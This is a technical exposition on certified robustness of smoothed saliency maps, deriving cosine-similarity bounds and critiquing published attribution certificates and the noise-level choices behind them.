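The easiest way to obtain $M$ is to divide every base map by its length, which makes $M = 1$. The length of the smoothed map, $\ell = \|\bar m(x)\|$, then measures how well the noisy maps agree, because $\ell^2$ is the average cosine between the maps of two independent noisy copies. Raw gradients of a probability need no $M$, and for them the earlier limit of $0.484\rho/\sigma^2$ can replace $\Delta$.

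#### Noise drawn from a ball

Wang and Kong, in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ instead of from a Gaussian. Base maps from the region where the balls around $x$ and $x+\delta$ overlap contribute equally to both averages and cancel. This leaves

$$\Delta = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two.

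Wang and Kong require $r > \rho/2$ so that the balls overlap. In high dimensions, balls that meet this condition can still share almost none of their volume. Two balls whose centers are one radius apart share 31 percent of their volume in three dimensions, but less than $10^{-40}$ of it in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

A random point in a high-dimensional ball is usually close to the center along any one direction. Its coordinate in that direction has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt{d+2}$ and is nearly Gaussian when $d$ is large. Ball noise of radius $r$ therefore gives almost the same $\Delta$ as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = r/\sqrt{d+2}$. A radius of 3.5 corresponds to $\sigma = 0.125$ for an MNIST image and 0.009 for an ImageNet image.

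### The widest angle

Suppose that the smoothed map has length $\ell$ and that a change to the image shifts it by a vector of length $s$. Let $k$ be the cosine of the angle between that shift and the original map. The cosine between the original map and the altered one is then

$$C(k) = \frac{\ell + sk}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + 2\ell s k + s^2}}, \qquad C'(k) = \frac{s^2(\ell k + s)}{(\ell^2 + 2\ell s k + s^2)^{3/2}}.$$

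If $s < \ell$, the derivative is negative below $k = -s/\ell$ and positive above it, so the cosine is lowest there. Substituting this value gives $\sqrt{1 - s^2/\ell^2}$, which falls as $s$ grows. The worst case is therefore $s = \Delta$, and the certificate is

$$\cos\big(\bar m(x),\, \bar m(x+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{\Delta^2}{\ell^2}} \qquad \text{if } \Delta < \ell.$$

If both maps are drawn as arrows from the origin, the tip of the altered map lies in a ball of radius $\Delta$ around the tip of the original. The angle between the maps is largest when the altered map is tangent to this ball. If $\Delta \ge \ell$, the ball contains the origin, so the altered map could point in any direction and this argument gives no guarantee.

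In the five-pixel network with $\sigma = 0.1$, both base maps have length 1.36 and the smoothed map has length 1.23. For an input change of length 0.02, $\Delta$ is 0.22 and the certified cosine is 0.985. It rises to 0.992 if we use the fact that neither map has negative entries. When pixel 4 is brightened by 0.02, the actual cosine is 0.999.

### Wang and Kong's perpendicular shift

In their May 2024 preprint, Wang and Kong carry out the same minimization and reach a different answer:

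$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + \Delta^2}}.$$

This is the cosine for a shift perpendicular to the original map, with $k = 0$. Their derivative with respect to the angle is correct, and it is zero at $k = -\Delta/\ell$. But they conclude that the only solutions are a perpendicular shift and no shift. At $k = 0$ the derivative $C'(k)$ is positive, so tilting the shift slightly backward lowers the cosine further.

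How much this matters depends on the length of the smoothed map. The table applies both formulas to Gaussian noise.

| Length $\ell$ | $\rho/\sigma$ | Perpendicular formula | Tangent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9M$ | 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| $0.9M$ | 0.4 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| $0.5M$ | 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| $0.5M$ | 0.4 | 0.845 | 0.773 |
| $0.3M$ | 0.2 | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| $0.3M$ | 0.4 | 0.687 | no guarantee |

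The perpendicular formula fails for two balls that barely overlap. Let the base map be $Mv$ throughout one ball and $-Mv$ in the rest of the other, where $v$ is any vector of length 1. The smoothed maps at the two centers are almost exactly $Mv$ and $-Mv$, so their cosine is $-1$. Here $\ell$ is almost $M$ and $\Delta$ is almost $2M$, so the perpendicular formula gives about $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$.

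The same construction works with Gaussian noise. The base map is $Mv$ on a half-space that holds 65 percent of the noisy copies and $-Mv$ elsewhere, so the smoothed map is $0.3Mv$. Moving the input by $0.4\sigma$ at a right angle to the boundary lowers that share to 49.4 percent, and the smoothed map becomes $-0.012Mv$. The cosine is again $-1$, whereas the perpendicular formula gives 0.687.

The perpendicular formula also fails when $\Delta$ is smaller than $\ell$. Let the base map be $(0.966, 0.258)M$ on a half-space with 57.9 percent of the copies and $(-0.966, 0.258)M$ elsewhere. A change of length $0.2\sigma$ lowers the share to 50 percent and moves the smoothed map from $(0.153, 0.258)M$ to $(0, 0.258)M$. The original smoothed map has length $0.3M$, and its cosine with the new one is 0.860, which is below the formula's 0.883 and just above the tangent bound of 0.847.

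Little room is left for a better certificate based on $\ell$ and $M$ alone. To see how much, let $\theta$ be the angle between the two smoothed maps, and let $w$ be the direction in their plane that is perpendicular to the altered map and leans toward the original. The average of $w \cdot m$ is $\ell\sin\theta$ at $x$ and 0 at $x+\delta$. Since $w \cdot m$ lies between $-M$ and $M$, the Gaussian inequality allows this drop only if

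$$\ell \sin\theta \le M\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

For $\ell = 0.3M$ and $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$, this raises the certified cosine only from 0.847 to 0.849. If $\ell$ is smaller than the right-hand side, a base map that switches between $Mv$ and $-Mv$ can reverse the direction of the smoothed map, so no certificate of this kind exists.

### The published figures

Wang and Kong applied their formula to integrated gradients, which multiply each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the pixel's average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Anani and colleagues list this work among earlier certificates for image-level similarity. The MNIST results below are for changes of length 0.5. IGR is a network trained to keep its integrated gradients stable.

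| Radius $r$ | Volume shared by the balls | Published floor, ordinary network | Published floor, IGR | Highest value the formula can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under $10^{-40}$ | 0.300 | 0.415 | 0.447 |
| 1.5 | under 0.001% | 0.339 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 0.414 | 0.521 | 0.449 |
| 3.5 | 4.5% | 0.506 | 0.639 | 0.464 |

The tangent bound certifies none of these settings, because $\Delta$ is $1.91M$ even at the largest radius and a smoothed map cannot be longer than $M$. The ImageNet floors, between 0.17 and 0.30, are also unsupported, because with a radius of 3.5 and a change of 0.5, the two balls share less than $10^{-160}$ of their volume.

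A separate problem is that several published floors are higher than the values in the last column, which assume the best possible case, in which all noisy maps are identical and $\ell = M$. Wang and Kong also calculated the largest change that keeps the cosine above 0.8 and the smallest radius that protects against a given change. For the ordinary network, those figures are too favorable as well.

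| Quantity for a cosine of 0.8 | Published | Perpendicular formula at best | Tangent bound at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, largest change with $r = 3.5$ | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change with $r = 3.5$ | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, smallest radius for a change of 0.5 | 48 | 198 | 252 |

One possible cause is that $M$ was too small. Wang and Kong consider integrated gradients well bounded because they satisfy completeness, which means that the entries add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the image and at the baseline. But completeness limits only the sum of the entries, not the length of the map. For example, entries of 100 and $-100$ add up to zero but form a vector of length 141. Dividing every map by its own length would have avoided this problem.

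A radius of 252 on ImageNet corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.65 for every pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that much noise would obscure the photograph.

### Why 200,000 attacks missed the error

Wang and Kong tested their floors by attacking each image 20 times, for a total of 200,000 attacked images per setting. No cosine fell below its floor. Real networks are rarely the worst case that a theorem has to cover, so this result is weaker confirmation than they took it to be. In a separate test on MNIST, they attacked maps within the distance that their formula certified for a cosine of 0.8. With a radius of 1, the three networks had cosines of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.88, but a rule that returned 0.8 for every image and network would also have passed this test.

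The attack was designed to push the top 100 pixels of an MNIST map, or the top 1,000 of a CIFAR-10 map, out of the top group, so it did not target the cosine either. It used an average over 300 noisy copies. Wang and Kong ran no attacks on ImageNet because the method required too much computation at that size.

On CIFAR-10 they also plotted the gap between the floor and the cosine under attack for the 200 images, out of 10,000, with the smallest gaps. They read the small positive gaps as a sign that the bound is tight, but a floor that is too high also produces small gaps.

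*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the attack. The method smooths the vectors that image encoders produce, and an image counts as protected if the cosine between its original and attacked vectors stays above 0.5. For the encoder CLIP and changes of length 8, 79.8 percent of images stayed protected under a standard attack that follows the gradient in fixed steps, but only 5.4 percent did under a version that adapts its step size.

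### Subtracting the sampling error

The certificate uses the exact length $\ell$, but a user has only the estimated map $\hat m(x)$, and random error tends to make that map too long. For example, if the noisy maps all had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the exact average would be zero, but the average of 50 of them would typically have length 0.14.

A short proof in *High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning* (2009) adapts easily to this problem. Let $E$ be the distance between the estimated map and the smoothed map. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of $E^2$ is at most $M^2/q$ and the average of $E$ is at most $M/\sqrt q$. Replacing one noisy copy changes $E$ by at most $2M/q$. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity with this property strays above its average, then gives

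$$E \le e = \frac{M}{\sqrt q}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

*Efficient and principled score estimation with Nyström kernel exponential families* (2017) states a bound of the same form for vectors that average to zero. Applying it directly would double $e$, because a base map minus its average can have length up to $2M$. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) includes a variance-based version, which gives a smaller margin when the noisy maps nearly agree.

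The margin, like the rest of the argument, does not depend on the number of pixels. With 8,192 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the margin for the whole map is $0.052M$.

The user can apply it in three ways, depending on which maps they want to compare. We write $\hat\ell$ for the length of the estimated map at $x$.

- For the two exact smoothed maps, the floor is $\sqrt{1 - \Delta^2/(\hat\ell - e)^2}$.
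- For the estimated map at $x$ and the exact map at $x+\delta$, it is $\sqrt{1 - (\Delta+e)^2/\hat\ell^2}$.
- For two estimated maps, it is $\sqrt{1 - (\Delta+2e)^2/\hat\ell^2}$, and the failure probability doubles.

Each formula applies only if the fraction under the root is below 1 and $\hat\ell$ is greater than $e$. The floors below are for $\hat\ell = 0.3M$, $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ for each estimate.

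| Sample count $q$ | Error $e$ | Both exact | Estimated and exact | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.149M$ | none | none | none |
| 10,000 | $0.047M$ | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | $0.015M$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Wang and Kong used 100,000 copies and estimated the sampling error with a normal approximation that treats the pixels as independent. They found that this error moved their floors by about 0.0001 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet, far less than the error from the perpendicular shift. These estimates rely on a large-sample approximation and carry no guarantee for a finite number of copies.

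### Keeping one vector fixed

Xia and colleagues avoid the second step by comparing the smoothed vector of the altered image with the unsmoothed vector of the original, which stays fixed. If every vector has length 1 and $s$ is the average cosine between the noisy vectors and the original, they prove that

$$\cos\big(\bar m(x+\delta),\, m(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

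whenever the right-hand side is positive. This is the earlier certificate for a fixed reference, applied to the rescaled cosine and carried over to the averaged vector.

The formula also covers two smoothed maps if the fixed vector is the direction of the smoothed map at $x$, which makes $s$ equal to $\ell$. For $\ell = 0.3$ and $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$, however, it certifies a cosine of only 0.15, while the tangent bound certifies 0.85. The formula is weaker here because its proof allows the altered smoothed vector to have length 1, although that vector can be no longer than $\ell + \Delta = 0.46$. The fixed-vector formula is better only when the noisy maps are almost identical, with $\ell$ above about 0.99.

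Both certificates improve when the noisy vectors agree more. Xia and colleagues increased this agreement without retraining the encoder, by adding a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the encoder's output. For CLIP, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies per image, the share of ImageNet photographs with a certified cosine above 0.5 rose from 2.6 to 94.3 percent at $\rho = 0.25$ and from zero to 37.2 percent at $\rho = 0.5$. The encoder's vectors summarize the content of an image, so these figures do not show how well saliency maps could be certified.

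### Why center smoothing gives weak cosine bounds

Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein that returns a central noisy output instead of an average, needs no limit on the length of a map. A few extremely long maps would ruin an average but have little effect on the center. To certify a change of length $\rho$, the method finds a radius $\hat R$ around the center that contains more than a share

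$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12 + \eta\right) + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the noisy outputs, where $\eta$ is an allowance for sampling error. With $\rho/\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the ball must contain about 87 percent of them. After any allowed change, it then still contains more than 55 percent.

The usual bound of $3\hat R$ relies on the triangle inequality, which the cosine distance $1 - \cos$ violates. For unit vectors, this distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the distance between two vectors can exceed the sum of their distances to a third, but it is never more than twice that sum. Kumar and Goldstein show that including this factor of two at each stage increases the bound from $3\hat R$ to $10\hat R$.

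Wang and Kong tried the method on smoothed gradient maps for MNIST, using a network trained to limit changes in its integrated gradients. They set $\sigma$ equal to the length of the change.

| Length of the change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on $1 - \cos$ | 1.207 | 1.729 | 1.843 | 1.907 | 1.998 |

A bound above 1 allows the two maps to be perpendicular, and a bound of 2 allows any angle. Wang and Kong concluded that center smoothing can be too loose for saliency maps, but they compared its valid bound with their own lower bounds, which looked much stronger but are invalid. The noise levels also differed. For a change of 0.5, the ball with radius 3.5 corresponds to $\rho/\sigma = 4$, a much harder case than the $\rho/\sigma = 1$ in the center-smoothing test.

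Much of the looseness comes from the choice of distance. Unlike the cosine distance, the angle between two maps satisfies the triangle inequality. It also ranks pairs of maps in the same order as the cosine distance, so the same center and ball work with the factor 3. If the published 1.207 came from the full factor of ten, $\hat R$ was about 0.12, or an angle of 28 degrees. Tripling the angle gives 85 degrees and a bound of 0.92 on $1 - \cos$. For the largest change, the bound would fall from 1.998 to about 1.35, which would still not rule out perpendicular maps.

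## What the noise level buys and costs

Every certificate so far depends on the ratio $\rho/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level would double the size of the changes a certificate covers if the smoothed scores stayed the same. Suppose a pixel has a smoothed score of 0.80 and $\rho = 0.1$. The second column shows $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.80) - 2\rho/\sigma)$, the highest exact score a rival pixel can have while the order of the two is still guaranteed.

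| Noise level $\sigma$ | Rival's limit, unlimited copies | Rival's limit, 8,192 copies | Pixel values pushed out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 63% |

The Hoeffding error is 0.031 in every row. Most of the gain in the limit comes at low noise levels. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.25 increases the limit by 0.40, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.07.

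The last column shows one drawback of adding noise, the share of noisy values that fall below black or above white. The figures come from a formula by Zhou and colleagues and assume that the original values are spread evenly over the brightness range. At $\sigma = 1$, most of the values the network receives are outside the range a photograph can contain.

### How noise changes the scores

Under heavy noise, a network may mistake a dog for something else. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to class $k$, and let $\bar m_k$ be the average map over those copies. The smoothed map is then

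$$\bar m(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \bar m_k(x).$$

If the software explains the class predicted for each noisy copy, the average mixes maps for "dog" with maps for "carpet". Explaining the dog score for every copy avoids this, but some of the maps then show what would raise the dog score in a picture that the network classifies as a carpet.

More noise tends to shrink the gaps between pixels' scores. Suppose a pixel on the dog's eye ranks in the top tenth on 90 percent of the noisy copies still labeled "dog" and on 20 percent of the others, while a pixel on the carpet does so on 10 and 40 percent. If 95 percent of copies keep the label at $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed scores are 0.865 and 0.115, and with unlimited copies their order is guaranteed for changes up to 0.29. If doubling the noise to $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves only half the copies with the label, the scores are 0.55 and 0.25, and the certified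 distance falls to 0.20.

In the five-pixel network, the label plays no part, but the scores of pixels 1 and 4 still drift together.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Gap between the two scores | Certified distance, unlimited copies | Copies needed to tell the scores apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.0044 | 17 |
| 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.0054 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.0057 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0058 | about 5,200 |

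The order of the two scores really does change at the seam, 0.0071 away, so no noise level can certify more than that. Beyond $\sigma = 0.01$, extra noise adds almost nothing to the certified distance and greatly increases the number of copies. (The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality with $\alpha = 0.05$ and does not yet allow for any change to the image.)

As $\sigma$ goes to infinity, the smoothed map stops depending on the image. By the Gaussian inequality, the smoothed scores of two images a distance $D$ apart differ by at most $2\Phi(D/2\sigma) - 1$. No two ImageNet inputs are more than 388 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so at $\sigma = 1{,}000$ no pixel's score could differ by more than 0.16 between any two photographs. A real network would fail to detect the object at a far lower noise level. In this limit a dog and a truck get the same map, so the similarity certificates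 are nearly perfect but the map is useless as an explanation.

### What SmoothGrad adds to the gradient

A Taylor expansion shows how the map changes when the noise is small. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the gradient map $M$ around $x$ and averaged over the noise. Odd powers of the noise cancel because the Gaussian is symmetric, which leaves

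$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x+\epsilon)\big] = M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2 M(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\nabla^4 M(x) + \dots$$

$\nabla^2$ sums the second derivatives with respect to each pixel, and $\nabla^4$ applies that operation twice. SmoothGrad is thus the ordinary gradient plus corrections that depend on how the gradient curves nearby.

Seo and colleagues found no separate smoothing term in this series and concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. But the corrections themselves do the smoothing. Take a gradient that ripples along one direction as $M(x) = \cos(kx)$. Each application of $\nabla^2$ multiplies it by $-k^2$, so the series becomes

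$$\cos(kx)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2k^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^4k^4}{8} - \dots\right) = \cos(kx)\,e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}.$$

Noise with $\sigma$ equal to a tenth of the ripple's wavelength leaves 82 percent of the ripple's height, and noise with $\sigma$ equal to half the wavelength leaves 0.7 percent. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by treating SmoothGrad as a convolution that blurs the network's output with a Gaussian before the gradient is taken.

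The series also requires a model with enough derivatives. In the five-pixel network, every higher derivative at $x$ is zero, so the series would give map $a$ at any noise level, whereas the true smoothed map is a blend of $a$ and $b$. Seo and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that networks can approximate any smooth function, but a ReLU network is still not smooth. A smooth function that closely follows such a network near a seam has very large higher derivatives, so the first few terms are a poor guide to the sum.

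The ripple example also shows that $\sigma$ determines which ripples stand out in the map. A ripple $\sin(kx)$ in the model's output has a gradient of height $k$, so differentiation magnifies fine ripples, and averaging over noise then suppresses them. The combined factor, $k\,e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$, is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$, which is a wavelength of about $6.3\sigma$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) calls such a combination a band-pass filter, because it weakens both very slow and very fast variation. Two noise levels can therefore give different maps of the same model. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists such changes among the known weaknesses of SmoothGrad. It also argues that noise can move the highlighted areas, not just change their strength, in which case averaging would blur them.

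The usual advice to set $\sigma$ at 10 to 20 percent predates this theory. It comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who in 2017 illustrated the range mainly with five gazelle photographs run through one network and noted that the ideal level depends on the image. They were not trying to certify anything, so their work gives no particular reason to use that range for a certificate.

### Stability when the training data change

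Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study a different kind of stability. They ask how much the map for a fixed image changes when the network is trained on different data. They state that this stability does not imply robustness to adversarial changes to the image.

Their *stability error* starts from the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets of the same size. The error is the largest expected difference in that distance between two training sets that differ in one example. Their *fidelity error* is the largest expected distance between the smoothed map and the base map. For a training set of fixed size, they prove that

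$$\text{stability error} \le U\left(\frac{A}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta\eta+1)}, \qquad \text{fidelity error} \le \Lambda_0\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

$U$ is the bound for the plain gradient, and $A$ and $\Lambda_0$ depend on the sizes of the network's weights. $\beta$ limits how sharply the training loss curves, and training step $t$ has size at most $\eta/t$. As the noise grows, the first bound falls and the second rises.

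As $\sigma$ grows, the bound falls more slowly than the $1/\sigma$ rate that Ye and Farnia give in their introduction, because the exponent is below 1. If $\beta\eta = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29 percent instead of 50 percent. Smoothing improves on $U$ only if $\sigma$ exceeds $A$, which is $1/9$ for a ten-layer network whose weight matrices all have a norm limit of 1.

The fidelity bound cannot hold for every ReLU network. The bound goes to zero with $\sigma$, but the base map jumps at boundaries between the network's linear regions, where even slight noise averages maps from both sides. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it does not prove that fidelity gets worse as $\sigma$ grows. Ye and Farnia tested this experimentally.

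Ye and Farnia split the training images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in half, trained a ResNet on each half, and compared the two networks' maps of the same test images. As $\sigma$ rose, the distance between the two networks' maps consistently fell, and the distance from the base maps consistently rose. Because two raw gradients also get closer when both become shorter, they also compared the 500 highest-scored pixels in each map, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. The table gives this fraction for gradient maps on ImageNet, with noise at 15 percent of the brightness range and 100 copies.

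| What differs between the two networks | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T) | 0.025 | 0.068 |

For different training images, smoothing raised the number of shared pixels among the top 500 from roughly 57 to 109, so almost four fifths still differed. On a measure of visual similarity, smoothing slightly reduced the agreement between Grad-CAM maps, from 0.872 to 0.846, and between integrated gradients for two newer architectures, from 0.268 to 0.242. Agreement was highest at a middle value of $\sigma$.

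Ye and Farnia conclude that the right noise level depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the cause of one network's mistake needs a map that is faithful to that network, while a doctor who wants to learn which parts of a retina indicate disease needs a map that would stay much the same if the network were retrained.

### Distortion or correct explanation

Fidelity in this sense assumes the base map is correct, which is open to dispute. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows whether the speckle in gradient maps shows real features of the model or a limitation of the method. If the network does rely on scattered pixels, smoothing hides that reliance.

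Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) take this side in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, arguing that ReLU networks depend on fine detail and that a smoothed map describes a surrogate, a different model with unknown properties. They define the *explanation gap* as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and the surrogate, summed over the data. They cannot measure this gap directly for most methods, so they instead use the change in a map's average spatial frequency. This frequency is high for speckled maps and low for smooth ones.

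SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27 percent for a small convolutional network (from 0.390 to 0.286, in units of $10^{-4}$), by 6 percent for ResNet-50, and by less than 1 percent for the transformer ViT-B/16. The substitute measures how fine the pattern is but not where it lies, so shifting a map sideways would produce no gap. The small change for the transformer therefore does not prove that its smoothed map highlights the same pixels as the unsmoothed one.

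The opposite view is that the gradient at a single point is not a good explanation in the first place. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), smoothing methods suggest that meaningful directions may emerge more clearly from local averages. Someone who asks why a network labels a photograph "dog" probably wants an answer that also holds for nearly identical photographs, and a gradient that reverses between two such photographs cannot provide one.

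For signed gradients, the smoothed map is exactly the gradient of the smoothed model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds the condition that the original model's gradient must not grow too fast. The map explains the model in use without distortion if people make predictions with the smoothed model at the same $\sigma$, but if they use the original model, the map explains a nearby model instead. The equality fails for a model that outputs only a label. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so averaging its gradient maps gives zero even though the share of votes for each label changes with the image.

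It also fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. A pixel whose positive and negative gradients cancel across the noisy copies then gets a high score, although the smoothed model does not respond to it. Taking the absolute value after averaging loses only the sign.

Sparsified maps depart further from the smoothed model's gradient because they also discard the size of each pixel's gradient. Suppose pixel A has a gradient of 100 on a tenth of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, while pixel B has a gradient of 1 on every copy. The smoothed model's gradient is the average, which is 10 for A and 1 for B. But if each noisy map keeps only its top pixel, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9. These scores correctly describe how often each pixel ranks near the top in the original model when noise is added, but they are not the smoothed model's gradient. Most certificates for top pixels apply to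 sparsified maps, so appealing to a smoothed model does not justify them.

### Making the model or the input less noisy

One way to reduce the trade-off is to train the model on noisy images, which leaves less for smoothing to remove. Smilkov and colleagues added noise both during training and when computing the map. Each step made the maps of an MNIST network and an ImageNet network look cleaner, and the two together worked best. Training on noise also helps the network classify noisy copies correctly, which reduces class mixing. However, it produces a new network that is often less accurate on clean images, and the new network's map does not explain the original network.

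Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLUs with smooth units before training. In their small convolutional network, this lowered the frequency of the plain gradient map from 0.390 to 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved with ReLUs. Adding SmoothGrad changed the frequency by only about 0.005. The plain gradient of such a network is already smooth, so there is less disagreement about whether to trust the plain map or the smoothed one.

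Another option is to remove the noise before the image reaches the network, as Xia and colleagues did for image encoders. The certificate remains valid, but the map may depend on what the denoiser adds. At high noise levels, the denoiser has to fill in detail from what it learned in training, and the network may respond to that added detail, such as an eye that wasn't in the original image.

AdaptGrad, by Zhou and colleagues, instead sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to its distance from black or white, whichever is closer, so that few noisy values leave the valid range. On ImageNet it gave sparser maps than SmoothGrad. It does not suit the certificates described here because its noise depends on the image. A completely black pixel gets no noise, so it stays black in every noisy copy. If an attacker brightens that pixel slightly, the noisy copies of the original and altered images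 no longer overlap, and the Gaussian inequality gives no useful bound. Clipping the noisy values keeps them in the valid range without this problem.

### Choosing the noise level and sample count together

Suppose a user has one ImageNet photograph, has time to compute 10,000 gradient maps, and wants to guarantee that at least half of the top 20 percent of pixels stay there under any change up to $\rho = 0.1$, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The base map is sparsified with $\tau = 0.2$. Let $K$ be the number of pixels in the top 20 percent. The guarantee holds if the pixel at rank $K/2$ provably stays above the one just below rank $3K/2$.

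The user first draws 450 copies at each of four noise levels, which leaves 8,200 for the certificate and gives an estimation error of 0.031. The scores and label shares below are invented for illustration, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| $\sigma$ | Copies that keep the label | Score at rank $K/2$ | Score below rank $3K/2$ | Rival's limit, 8,200 copies | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
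| 0.1 | 97% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.09 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.33 | about 1,100 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.37 | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.32 | about 60,000 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, the scores are far apart, but the allowance for the change is so large that even the exact averages would fail. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the exact averages would pass, but the gap is too small for this sampling budget. Both 0.2 and 0.3 work, but 0.2 is the better choice because more noisy copies keep the label and the map stays closer to the original model's.

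The user then draws 8,200 fresh copies at $\sigma = 0.2$ and computes the certificate from those alone. Because the first batch was used only to choose $\sigma$, trying four noise levels requires no correction to $\alpha$. About 1,100 copies would be enough if the trial scores were exact, but some pixels rank high partly by luck, so sorting 150,528 noisy estimates exaggerates the gaps. The extra copies allow for a smaller gap in the final run and may be enough to certify more than half of the top pixels. With more time, the user could also try values between 0.1 and 0.2 in the first batch, since a lower noise level that still passes would give a more faithful map with the same guarantee.
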